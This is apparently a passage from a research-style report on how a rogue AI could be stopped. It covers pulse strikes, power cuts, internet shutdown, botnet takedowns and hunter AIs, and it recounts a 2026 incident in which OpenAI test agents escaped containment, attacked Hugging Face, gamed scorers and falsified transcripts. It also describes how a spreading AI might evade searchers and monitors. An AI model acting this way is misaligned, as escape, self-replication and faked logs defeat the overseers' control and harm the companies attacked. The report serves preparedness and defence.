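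After reading his remark about long cables, a forum user called voyantvoid wondered whether manufacturers could attach such cables to AI chips on purpose, as a cheap alternative to building in an off switch. Somebody would have to fit them long before the emergency, and the chips' owners, or people working for the AI, could remove them.

The strong part of the pulse also covers a small area. The warhead must generally explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce the strongest fields on the ground. One such explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the maximum field strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland, receive more than three quarters of the maximum. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's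 land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150.

Higher explosions reach further but produce weaker fields. In 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, causing a powerful pulse, according to the Ukrainian news site 112.ua. That was about four times as high as Vermeer's limit, and electronics have changed greatly since then, so the test can't establish what a lower explosion would do to a modern data centre.

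The attackers couldn't set off all the warheads together, because each explosion ionises the atmosphere, which needs an unknown time to recover before the next one can work properly. The first pulse would therefore warn the AI about the others. The AI might then save some of its machines by turning them off, since whether a device is switched on affects how much damage it suffers.

### Vermeer's four assumptions

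Vermeer argues that a pulse attack would make sense only if four assumptions were true.

| Assumption | Why he doubts it |
|---|---|
| The pulse would damage enough of the electronics that the AI needs | Shielding, cables and built-in protection vary so much that only a real explosion could show the effect |
| The United States would have enough suitable warheads and missiles | It could probably cover a list of known sites, such as one country's data centres, but a global attack would probably take hundreds |
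| The AI would suffer more than people would | It might have shielded robots or backups, while people would lose the power and communications they needed to fight it |
| Other nuclear powers would not strike back | Without an explanation that they believed, they would see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear war |

He considers it extremely unlikely that all four assumptions would hold, particularly for a global attack. The doubt about electronics may be less serious than it looks, because a pulse that spared the AI's chips could still cut off their electricity by damaging the grid. But hospitals and waterworks depend on the same grid, so damaging it would make the third assumption harder to satisfy.

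Some of the assumptions also conflict. Using more warheads would do more damage to the AI, but it would hurt more people and alarm more governments. To avoid retaliation, the United States would have to explain the plan to Russia and China beforehand, and the more officials who discussed it, the more chances the AI would have to find out. Smith and colleagues ran an exercise in which players advised on a response to an attack by rogue AI agents, and establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. But a government that stopped to collect that proof would give the AI time to prepare.

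### Cutting the power

For an AI at known sites, Vermeer prefers the much simpler option of cutting power to a group of data centres or a whole region. This sends no missiles across a border, and engineers can reverse it within hours if it was a mistake.

In March, firefighters containing a blaze at one of the AWS sites in the UAE shut off both its electricity and its generators. They needed to do both because large data centres keep backup power in case the grid fails. An authority that ordered the utility to cut the line but forgot the generators might do no more than warn the AI.

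The weights would survive on the storage drives, which is useful if investigators want to examine the model or if the alarm turns out to be false. But somebody would have to guard the building or remove the drives, or a sympathiser could switch everything on again.

A power cut is also easier to prepare in secret than an air attack, because a few technicians can do it with equipment that is already there. If they cut the grid supply, generators and batteries at the same time, the model has no time to copy itself. They still have to hide the order from the AI until then, which would be difficult if it could read the utility's email or ran part of the grid. They also need control of the site, so the method doesn't work against a hostile state that wants to keep its AI running.

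### One building, one company, many copies

Weapons can almost certainly stop a model that runs only on known hardware. A government that controls the site would do better to cut the power, so it would need weapons mainly when the hardware is in a country that refuses to cooperate. It would then have to hit every site and every backup before the weights could be copied elsewhere.

The attacker would also have to justify the strike. Kubo Mačák, an expert on the laws of war quoted by mitk.am, says that a data centre counts as a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. A data centre running military AI could meet the first condition. Under these rules, it would be hard to justify attacking a rogue AI on rented servers in a country at peace.

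Strikes on a guarded AI project would delay it, possibly for a long time. Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, was still replacing equipment in the UAE after six months. A developer that couldn't buy new chips might wait much longer. But engineers who survive an attack can use what they know at another site, and at MiroHost the staff were sheltering elsewhere when the missile arrived. An open attack also risks retaliation, which is one reason states that want to hold back a rival might choose secret sabotage instead.

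Against an AI that has copied itself onto unidentified computers, weapons seem close to useless. Attackers need to know a computer's location to hit it with a drone. An electromagnetic pulse doesn't require an exact location, but the 150 explosions in Vermeer's example would leave nine tenths of the world's land outside the strongest fields. Vermeer did not analyse conventional strikes on power plants and computing sites for this case, because he concluded after a brief look that they would be hard to carry out globally. Attackers could bomb the largest data centres on the suspicion that some copies were running there, but they would mostly destroy other people's computers, including some that they needed to search for the AI.

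## Could an AI that has spread across the internet be cut off and removed?

A capable AI that had spread across the internet probably couldn't be cut off and removed with today's tools. No government has a practical way to switch off the whole internet, and a shutdown would leave copies of the AI running on the machines they had already reached. Police and security researchers have had more success against botnets (networks of computers that criminals have hijacked) by joining them in disguise. But many infected machines stayed infected for years, and one botnet returned within a year of its removal.

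### How close is an AI that spreads by itself?

In a 2024 post, METR described a scenario it called rogue replication, in which AI agents obtain money and computers, run more copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale, but it was writing about future models.

AISI has separately tested some of the skills a model would need to replicate, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud company. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI still thought models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13%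 of the time. The models were also weakest at the last stages, which are starting a copy on a new machine and keeping access to it. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

In May 2026, Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), which tested the stages together. The researchers told models to break into another computer and start a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke in on all 36 runs but left a working copy only twice. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, broke in on 35 of the 36 runs in which it didn't refuse, and left a working copy 29 times. The newer model improved only in the late stages that AISI had found hardest.

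In these tests, Claude installed Qwen, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, instead of copying itself. Claude's own files aren't available for transfer, as Min (2026) explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. Qwen models did copy themselves. A small one, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in a third of the runs in which it didn't refuse. In another experiment, it spread from Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt.

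The targets were easy. Each had one planted flaw and none of a real company's defences, and the prompt named the machine to attack. The machines also had suitable AI chips, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines with such chips that are reachable and badly protected, but they didn't test this. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes a security expert who points out that malware has been copying itself for decades. The program's ability to work out for itself how to enter a machine is new.

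In October 2026, Anthropic tested whether small models could get around the shortage of chips by spreading across cheap, poorly protected devices such as TV boxes and smart ovens. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns* that models with under 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests with some of the security steps removed. Anthropic expected small models to complete it by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate, although they would probably spread slowly.

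Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration", and that other sceptics said models were too big to move around efficiently. In Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said the possibility was worth considering but that nobody yet knew how likely it was.

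A model small enough to run on a TV box is much less capable than the best models, which need far more hardware. A rogue AI may therefore have to choose between running in many places and being much more capable than its pursuers. Smaller models keep improving, so this tradeoff may not last.

AISI had no evidence yet of models trying to copy themselves without instructions, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Agents have since broken into outside systems during tests, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) recounts, but the article doesn't report that any of them set up copies there. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents. Who started the first copy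 may make little difference to the people removing the copies.

### Could anyone turn off the internet?

A copy of the AI that can't reach the internet can't spread through it or coordinate with other copies. Vermeer therefore examined whether the United States could shut down the internet, and considered three parts of it that a government might attack.

The first is routing, which determines the path data takes. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks. Each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on, so that every network can determine where to send data. A few very large networks, called Tier 1 networks, connect the rest. If all the Tier 1 networks stopped announcing their routes at the same moment, almost the whole internet would become unreachable.

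A government would have to control nearly all of these companies at once. No official list of them exists, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. Automatic systems would also detect the disruption and might reverse it. Even if the shutdown worked, a capable AI might set up new routes through smaller networks that it controlled. The US government might be able to cut the country off from the rest of the world by ordering the American companies to act, but any copies of the AI already inside the country would remain.

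The domain name system is more concentrated. It works like a phone book, turning names people can remember into the numerical addresses computers use. It has 13 root servers at the top, which 12 organisations operate through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer considers the domain name system the easier target.

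But many other computers keep copies of the domain name system's records, so Vermeer expects most lookups to fail only after about a day. That is long enough for an AI to save the addresses it needs, after which it wouldn't need the system at all. He calls the system "a solution to a human problem", since people remember names and machines can use numbers directly. A shutdown might therefore do more to stop the rogue AI's human opponents from finding one another than to stop the AI.

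The physical connections remain. Networks pass traffic to one another in buildings called internet exchange points, and undersea cables carry more than 99% of the traffic between continents. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points, and another database lists more than 1,000 with at least two networks connected. In early 2025, more than 600 undersea cables were in use or planned.

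Internet traffic is very unevenly distributed across exchange points and cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. That would slow an AI that had to move large files between continents. But satellites, connections within countries and the private links of large technology companies would still work, and a short message such as "move now" needs very little capacity. He considers complete physical disconnection impossible in any useful time because it would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

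These operations would also be hard to keep secret from the AI, because even the plan against the domain name system needs 12 organisations in four countries to cooperate.

Shutting down the internet would hurt people immediately, because banks, emergency services, factories and armies all use it. The officials looking for the remaining copies of the AI would also have to organise the search without the internet. After a successful shutdown, somebody would still have to remove the AI from every machine it had reached.

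### What botnets show

Police have removed unwanted software from hundreds of thousands of other people's computers. In an ordinary botnet, criminals send commands to infected computers, often without the owners' knowledge, and can use them to steal passwords, send spam or infect more machines.

GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords, was one of the hardest to stop. According to the US Justice Department, it had infected between 500,000 and a million computers and cost its victims more than $100 million. It had no central server for the police to seize. Each infected computer kept a list of others and exchanged instructions with them.

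Investigators and security researchers disabled the botnet by getting their own computers accepted as members of its network, then spreading false contact lists until the infected machines were connecting mainly to computers that the investigators controlled. Courts also let them take over the web addresses that the botnet used as a fallback. The Justice Department announced the operation in June 2014. In July it reported that the criminals had lost control of nearly all the infected machines.

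This covert operation succeeded against a network built to resist such attacks. But by the time of that July report, the number of infected computers had fallen by only 31%, because cleaning each one was usually up to its owner. A new version of the software also appeared that month. The man accused of running the botnet was in Russia, where American police couldn't arrest him.

The Conficker worm shows how long it can take to clean infected machines. It began spreading through Windows computers in November 2008, using a flaw that Microsoft had repaired a month earlier. Every day, infected machines generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and blocked or registered the addresses. In 2009 the criminals behind Conficker released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day. The group mostly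 kept up, and the criminals made little use of the infected machines. But Microsoft found Conficker on about 1.7 million computers at the end of 2011, more than three years after the repair became available.

In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers of the Emotet botnet. Infected machines then downloaded an update from the German police that removed the software in April. By November, criminals were rebuilding Emotet using another botnet.

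All three operations cut off the criminals, at least for a while. Removing the software was much harder, and Emotet returned even after it was removed, because the people who knew how to build it were still free. An AI with one hidden backup could return in a similar way.

### Why a scattered AI is different

The investigators could neutralise GameOver Zeus by separating the infected computers from the people who gave them orders, because an infected computer doesn't make plans of its own. A copy of a capable AI could plan for itself. If investigators cut it off from every other copy, it could continue its work and look for another connection.

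The AI could also change its methods. Conficker's creators took months to respond to the group blocking their web addresses, and GameOver Zeus never identified its false contacts. An AI might notice that some of its supposed copies gave odd answers, and it could require each copy to prove its identity with a secret key.

Capturing a copy would help the investigators more. If its weights, instructions and keys were still on the machine, they might learn how it recognised other copies and which ones it had contacted. They could also test it on isolated hardware or use it to join the network in disguise. The other copies would presumably expect this and change their keys when one disappeared, so the investigators would have to take the machine without the others noticing.

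The AI's need for storage and computing power also makes it easier to find. The program behind a botnet is usually tiny and runs on any home computer, but the largest model in Palisade's tests took up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two powerful data-centre chips. Moving and running it creates large file transfers, heavy chip use and new programs on the machine, all of which investigators could look for.

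But Air and colleagues give several reasons why these signs might not be enough. The model varied how it moved the files and set up each machine, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Companies that work with AI also move models and run them all day. Many people run Qwen legally, so finding it on a computer doesn't show who put it there.

Suppose that 100,000 computers lawfully run a certain public model and 500 run rogue copies of it. A detector that finds 95% of the rogue copies and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones would flag 475 rogue copies and 1,000 lawful ones. If the authorities shut down every computer on the list, about two thirds of those shut down would be lawful, and 25 rogue copies would still be running.

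### How would the searchers know they had finished?

The searchers also need to estimate how many copies they haven't found. Ecologists have a similar problem with fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Searchers could compare two independent searches in the same way. If the first search finds *a* copies, the second finds *b*, and *c* copies appear in both, the estimated total is

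*N* = *a* × *b* / *c*.

If one team finds 400 copies from network traffic, another finds 300 from electricity use, and 240 are on both lists, the estimated total is 400 × 300 / 240 = 500. The two lists together contain 460 different copies, so about 40 have not yet been found.

The method assumes that a copy missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. An AI that knew about both searches could break this assumption by putting some copies on machines with little traffic and normal electricity use. The two teams would then mostly find the same easily detected copies, and their estimate of the total would be too low. In the worst case, they would announce that they had found every copy while the best-hidden ones kept running.

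Fortunately, the searchers may not have to find every running copy at once. What matters is how many new copies each one makes before somebody removes it. If a copy makes *r* attempts an hour, each attempt has a probability *p* of producing another working copy, and the copy survives for *T* hours, the average number of successors is

*m* = *p* × *r* × *T*.

The population grows when *m* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In Palisade's experiments, replication took between 30 and 60 minutes, and the researchers cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. At one attempt an hour, a copy makes 240 attempts in ten days. If only 1% of them work, it leaves 2.4 successors on average. To bring that below one, defenders would have to remove each copy within 100 hours, or about four days. If 10% of attempts worked, they would have ten hours.

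Real copies would soon run out of suitable machines to attack, so these figures are not a forecast. They do show that defenders can make progress by finding copies sooner or by fixing the flaws that let them in. If each copy produced only half a successor on average, a thousand copies would shrink to about one after ten generations.

The formula doesn't cover a copy that isn't trying to spread. Weights on a disconnected drive create no traffic and use no electricity, so a search for running copies will never find them. A sympathiser, or a timed program on an unchecked machine, could restart the AI years later. A search that brought *m* below 1 would therefore have to continue long after the last known copy was gone.

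### Sending one AI after another

If people are too slow to search all these machines, they could give the job to another AI. Vermeer discusses two versions, both hypothetical.

His RAND colleague Edward Geist came up with the first, which he calls digital vermin. These programs would spread through the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the computing power it needs, like rabbits eating the grass on a sheep farm. They could do this without recognising the rogue AI or understanding its plans, but they would have to keep changing to survive its attempts to remove them. They would also take computing power from hospitals and banks. Their makers could build in a way to switch them off afterwards, but the rogue AI might find and use it first.

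The second, a "hunter/killer AI", would look for the rogue AI on each computer and delete it. It would have to be capable enough to beat its target and still obey people, and Vermeer suspects that it may not be possible to build an AI that does both. Restricting what it can do would give the rogue AI an advantage, but leaving it unrestricted could leave its makers with two AIs that they can't control.

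The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power. Its owners could give it entire data centres, while the rogue AI would have to collect computing power machine by machine, against resistance. If more computing power makes an AI more capable, this might compensate for the hunter's restrictions. This is one of the few cases where the capability gap might favour the humans.

Someone has already tried this on a program much simpler than an AI. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows. An unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. Blaster did nothing to resist removal, but Welchia was crude and produced so much traffic that it disrupted many networks, including one belonging to the US Navy and Marine Corps.

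Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than his other options, although he calls them highly speculative. He also suggests combining all three options, starting with the hunter AI, then shutting down the internet to stop surviving copies from spreading or coordinating, and using an electromagnetic pulse as a last resort.

The order matters because the hunter needs the internet as much as its target does. If the authorities disconnect everything first, the hunter can't reach the remaining copies of the rogue AI, but if they wait for the hunter to finish, the rogue AI can keep spreading. They could avoid part of this problem by installing the hunter on important computers before any emergency, but the rogue AI might then find a copy and study its weaknesses.

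### What would have to be ready beforehand

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread around the world. He thinks this makes prevention more important, and he wants governments to agree on plans before a crisis, while they still have time to negotiate.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), gives a more detailed list of what an emergency shutdown would need, covering four kinds of measure.

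| Measure | What it could involve | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking down the AI | Following network addresses to the hardware; recognising text that the AI has written | May be "effectively impossible" if the copies run on home computers or a botnet |
| Slowing its spread | Identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job sites; repairing software flaws; asking the public not to help | Has to be in place at most of the services the AI might use |
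| Last-resort shutdown | Switching off data centres, or parts of the power grid | Fairly simple for data centres, but perhaps not feasible for an AI on personal computers |
| Protecting society | Automatic safeguards that stop a failure spreading through markets, power grids or supply chains | Limits the damage without removing the AI |

The first measure depends on knowing where the hardware is. Barnett and colleagues think governments could start tracking shipments of AI chips now, since this needs no new technology. In their assessment, chips that reliably report their own location don't yet exist even as working prototypes, and neither do good ways to monitor or restrict AI on consumer computers. A register of data-centre chips would help the searchers if the AI needed such chips, but it would leave out the TV boxes and gaming computers that a smaller model could use.

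Identity checks may be the most useful measure for stopping an AI early. In AISI's tests, models were best at the first stages of replication, obtaining money and computing power, and a check at these stages could stop an AI before it had made any copies. Identity checks would not stop an AI that broke into machines instead of renting them, as the models did in Palisade's tests. A criminal or a sympathiser could also open an account on the AI's behalf.

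These preparations don't depend much on secrecy, because a model that has read about identity checks or chip registers in its training data still has to get past them. Hunting down individual copies depends more on secrecy. GameOver Zeus fell because its operators didn't realise in time that the computers on its contact lists belonged to investigators. A rogue AI would have good reason to look early on for any published plan to do the same to it.

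## What happened when people had to find and stop AI agents?

In the best-documented case, people stopped the agents' attack within days but took another week to find out whose agents they were. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. Its engineers shut the agents out before learning that they came from OpenAI. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had not noticed that they were attacking another company.

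The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some inferred that Hugging Face's computers might hold useful information.

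### About 700 agents working together

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the agents, report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

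The agents' message board is better evidence about coordination than AISI's tests, in which a model attacks a network alone. More than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of its first message. One became a kind of manager and handed out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues examined 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this manager. The agents also agreed on signals for vetoing or halting one another's work. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

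The group reached some goals that no agent could have reached alone, but it was less unified than Karnofsky's argument might suggest. The manager reported "too many duplicate efforts".

### Warnings at OpenAI

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as an admission that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

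By then the agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied them with software packages. They used it so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody had authorised. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and built a replacement server. The tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood why the message board mattered.

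OpenAI's staff may have worried less about the June alert because they knew exactly which test had caused it. Models in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, so suspicious traffic has an innocent explanation. A bank would have no such explanation for a stranger scanning its network.

### Hugging Face cuts the connection

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* reports that the company's engineers recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first of these took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, on an outside computer that the agents were using as a base. The agents reached Hugging Face's own systems on Saturday 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports 7,677 actions that day, or one every 11 seconds.

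Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, credits the detection of the break-in to combined alerts from a language model that sorts security alerts. According to noze, the later timeline is more critical. Several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but the alerts did not get a high enough priority, so nobody put them together while it was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

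On Monday 13 July, Hugging Face's security team cut the agents' network access. The last agent action the team recovered took place at 14:14 UTC. The attack may have been weakening already, because many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so it can't have ended those runs in response.

### Finding the owner

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it had reported it to the police but could not name a culprit. It said the attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed, or a model with public weights. In fact, an unreleased OpenAI research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

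The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. On 19 July, a security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network, but at first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face.

While investigating the alert, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. On 20 July they warned Hugging Face, which said it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies now had enough evidence to connect the cases, and OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

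Each company held only part of the evidence. OpenAI found its part by investigating a later intrusion into its own systems, so the discovery might have taken much longer if the agents had stopped after 13 July.

### Shutting down the test

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, took control of the machine their test environment ran on, and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its task in the intended way.

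These agents ran on a different internal model from the one behind most of the July attack. They regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Cutting the connection had protected Hugging Face, but it had not removed what the earlier agents had left inside OpenAI.

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 folders that the agents had used for messages. They also blocked new runs of the test and began to rebuild the affected systems. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family. On 29 July, they found and stopped one more version, which had produced little traffic.

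Nothing suggests that this last version was hiding. OpenAI overlooked it on its own computers during an emergency search for every copy. Investigators who had to search other people's computers would presumably overlook many more.

### What the responders could see

Hugging Face could see what the agents did but not how many there were. Its timeline refers to a single "autonomous AI agent", and the figure of 700 comes from OpenAI's records. During its counter-attack, Hugging Face retrieved some logs from the outside computer the agents had used as a base, and its reconstruction would have been much poorer without them.

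Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and the successful ones were hard to find among them. The agents had also encoded much of their data. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the data. Hugging Face therefore used AI systems for the analysis. Safeguards on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and finished in hours work that it says would usually take days.

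OpenAI had much better records, including the agents' written reasoning, but even these were incomplete. Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which lacked a small part of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they checked, they found falsified parts where an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. All the falsification they saw was small-scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues had not read OpenAI's report before they published, and neither report explains the difference.

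The agents mostly tried to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

On 12 July, the agents held working credentials for the messaging service that Hugging Face's staff used. The secrets they read on 19 July included credentials for OpenAI's own security-monitoring tool. Nothing in OpenAI's report suggests that the agents used either set of credentials to follow the investigation, but a system trying to avoid shutdown could have read the responders' plans as they made them. Responders should therefore have a way to talk that doesn't depend on the network they are investigating.

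### How long each step took

The dates in the two companies' reports give the following intervals.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of OpenAI's package server, 26 June | OpenAI takes it offline, 5 July | 9 days |
| Agents regain internet access, 8 July | Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | 11 days |
| Agents reach Hugging Face's systems, 11 July | Hugging Face cuts their access, 13 July | About 2½ days |
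| Hugging Face cuts their access, 13 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack, 20 July | 7 days |
| Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI begins to stop the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert at OpenAI, 19 July | OpenAI stops the last version it found, 29 July | 10 days |

In another case, which took longer to discover, OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI discovered the access in August, one to three months later, and notified the Australian government in September. For an outside body that has to protect its own systems, a developer's delay in reporting such access may matter as much as its delay in discovering it.

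These times partly reflect an unusual advantage. The models ran on OpenAI's hardware, so OpenAI could stop an agent by ending its run, however many outside computers the agent had reached. No agent is known to have resisted a worldwide hunt. On the other hand, the staff weren't expecting such an attack and had no procedure for one, so a better-prepared company might respond much faster.

We can also learn little from these cases about a contest with a far more capable opponent. Hugging Face's engineers thought a capable human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. The agents' main advantages were numbers and speed, which made ordinary weaknesses easier to find and the successful attack harder to notice. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the three outside investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The next group of agents may care more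 about whether people are watching.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the same attack would have caused an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. RAND had already explored a similar problem in Robot Insurgency, a National Security Council exercise in which participants had to advise the President during a global cyberattack (Smith et al., October 2025).

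The attackers in the scenario were rogue AI agents, but the participants also considered other culprits, including China and terrorists. The responses they wanted depended on whom they blamed, and these responses were incompatible. For example, a President who blamed China might threaten to retaliate. If a rogue AI was responsible, it would have no cities or trade for him to threaten. He might also need China's help to shut down the computers it was using, and his threat would make that help harder to get.

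Something similar happened to Hugging Face on a much smaller scale. It treated the break-in as a crime until it learned who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". That took a week, even though both companies were willing to share evidence. Two hostile governments would probably share less evidence and be less willing to believe each other. If an AI had escaped its developer, there might also be no records like OpenAI's to check.

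Many of RAND's participants thought the United States lacked the means to respond to an attack of this kind. If a rogue AI was behind it, they said, an effective response might be almost impossible because the AI had already spread so far. RAND's designers had written that spread into the scenario, so the exercise can't show how likely it is. The exercise is better evidence of how officials might reason under pressure, although it was run only four times. To prepare for a crisis, the participants wanted fast analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand an attack, and a detailed response plan.

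### Deciding when to stop

In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) studied what an emergency plan for such incidents would need. They define loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. They found that governments and companies did not agree on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs mattered most. Detection depended mainly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders did little to check.

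The report also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Almost a year after it came out, on-call staff at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board and let them continue. The staff had noticed behavior that mattered, but they had no rule for deciding whether it was serious enough to stop a test.

Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write such rules and practise them regularly. They want governments to consider making companies report incidents, and to protect employees who raise concerns. Compulsory reporting might have shortened the wait in the Medicare case, depending on the deadline. They also want better ways to contain an AI, but warn that containment may fail if the AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it.

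OpenAI has adopted stricter rules since July. It wants its monitors, which read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. At the pace of 11 July, agents would take about 160 actions in each half-hour. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement when it already knew what to look for.

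METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

OpenAI is also working on a system that will end a test if the people it alerts don't respond quickly. This would have helped on 19 July, when the agents had more than five hours to continue after the first alert, but not on 27 June, when people responded and decided to let the test run.
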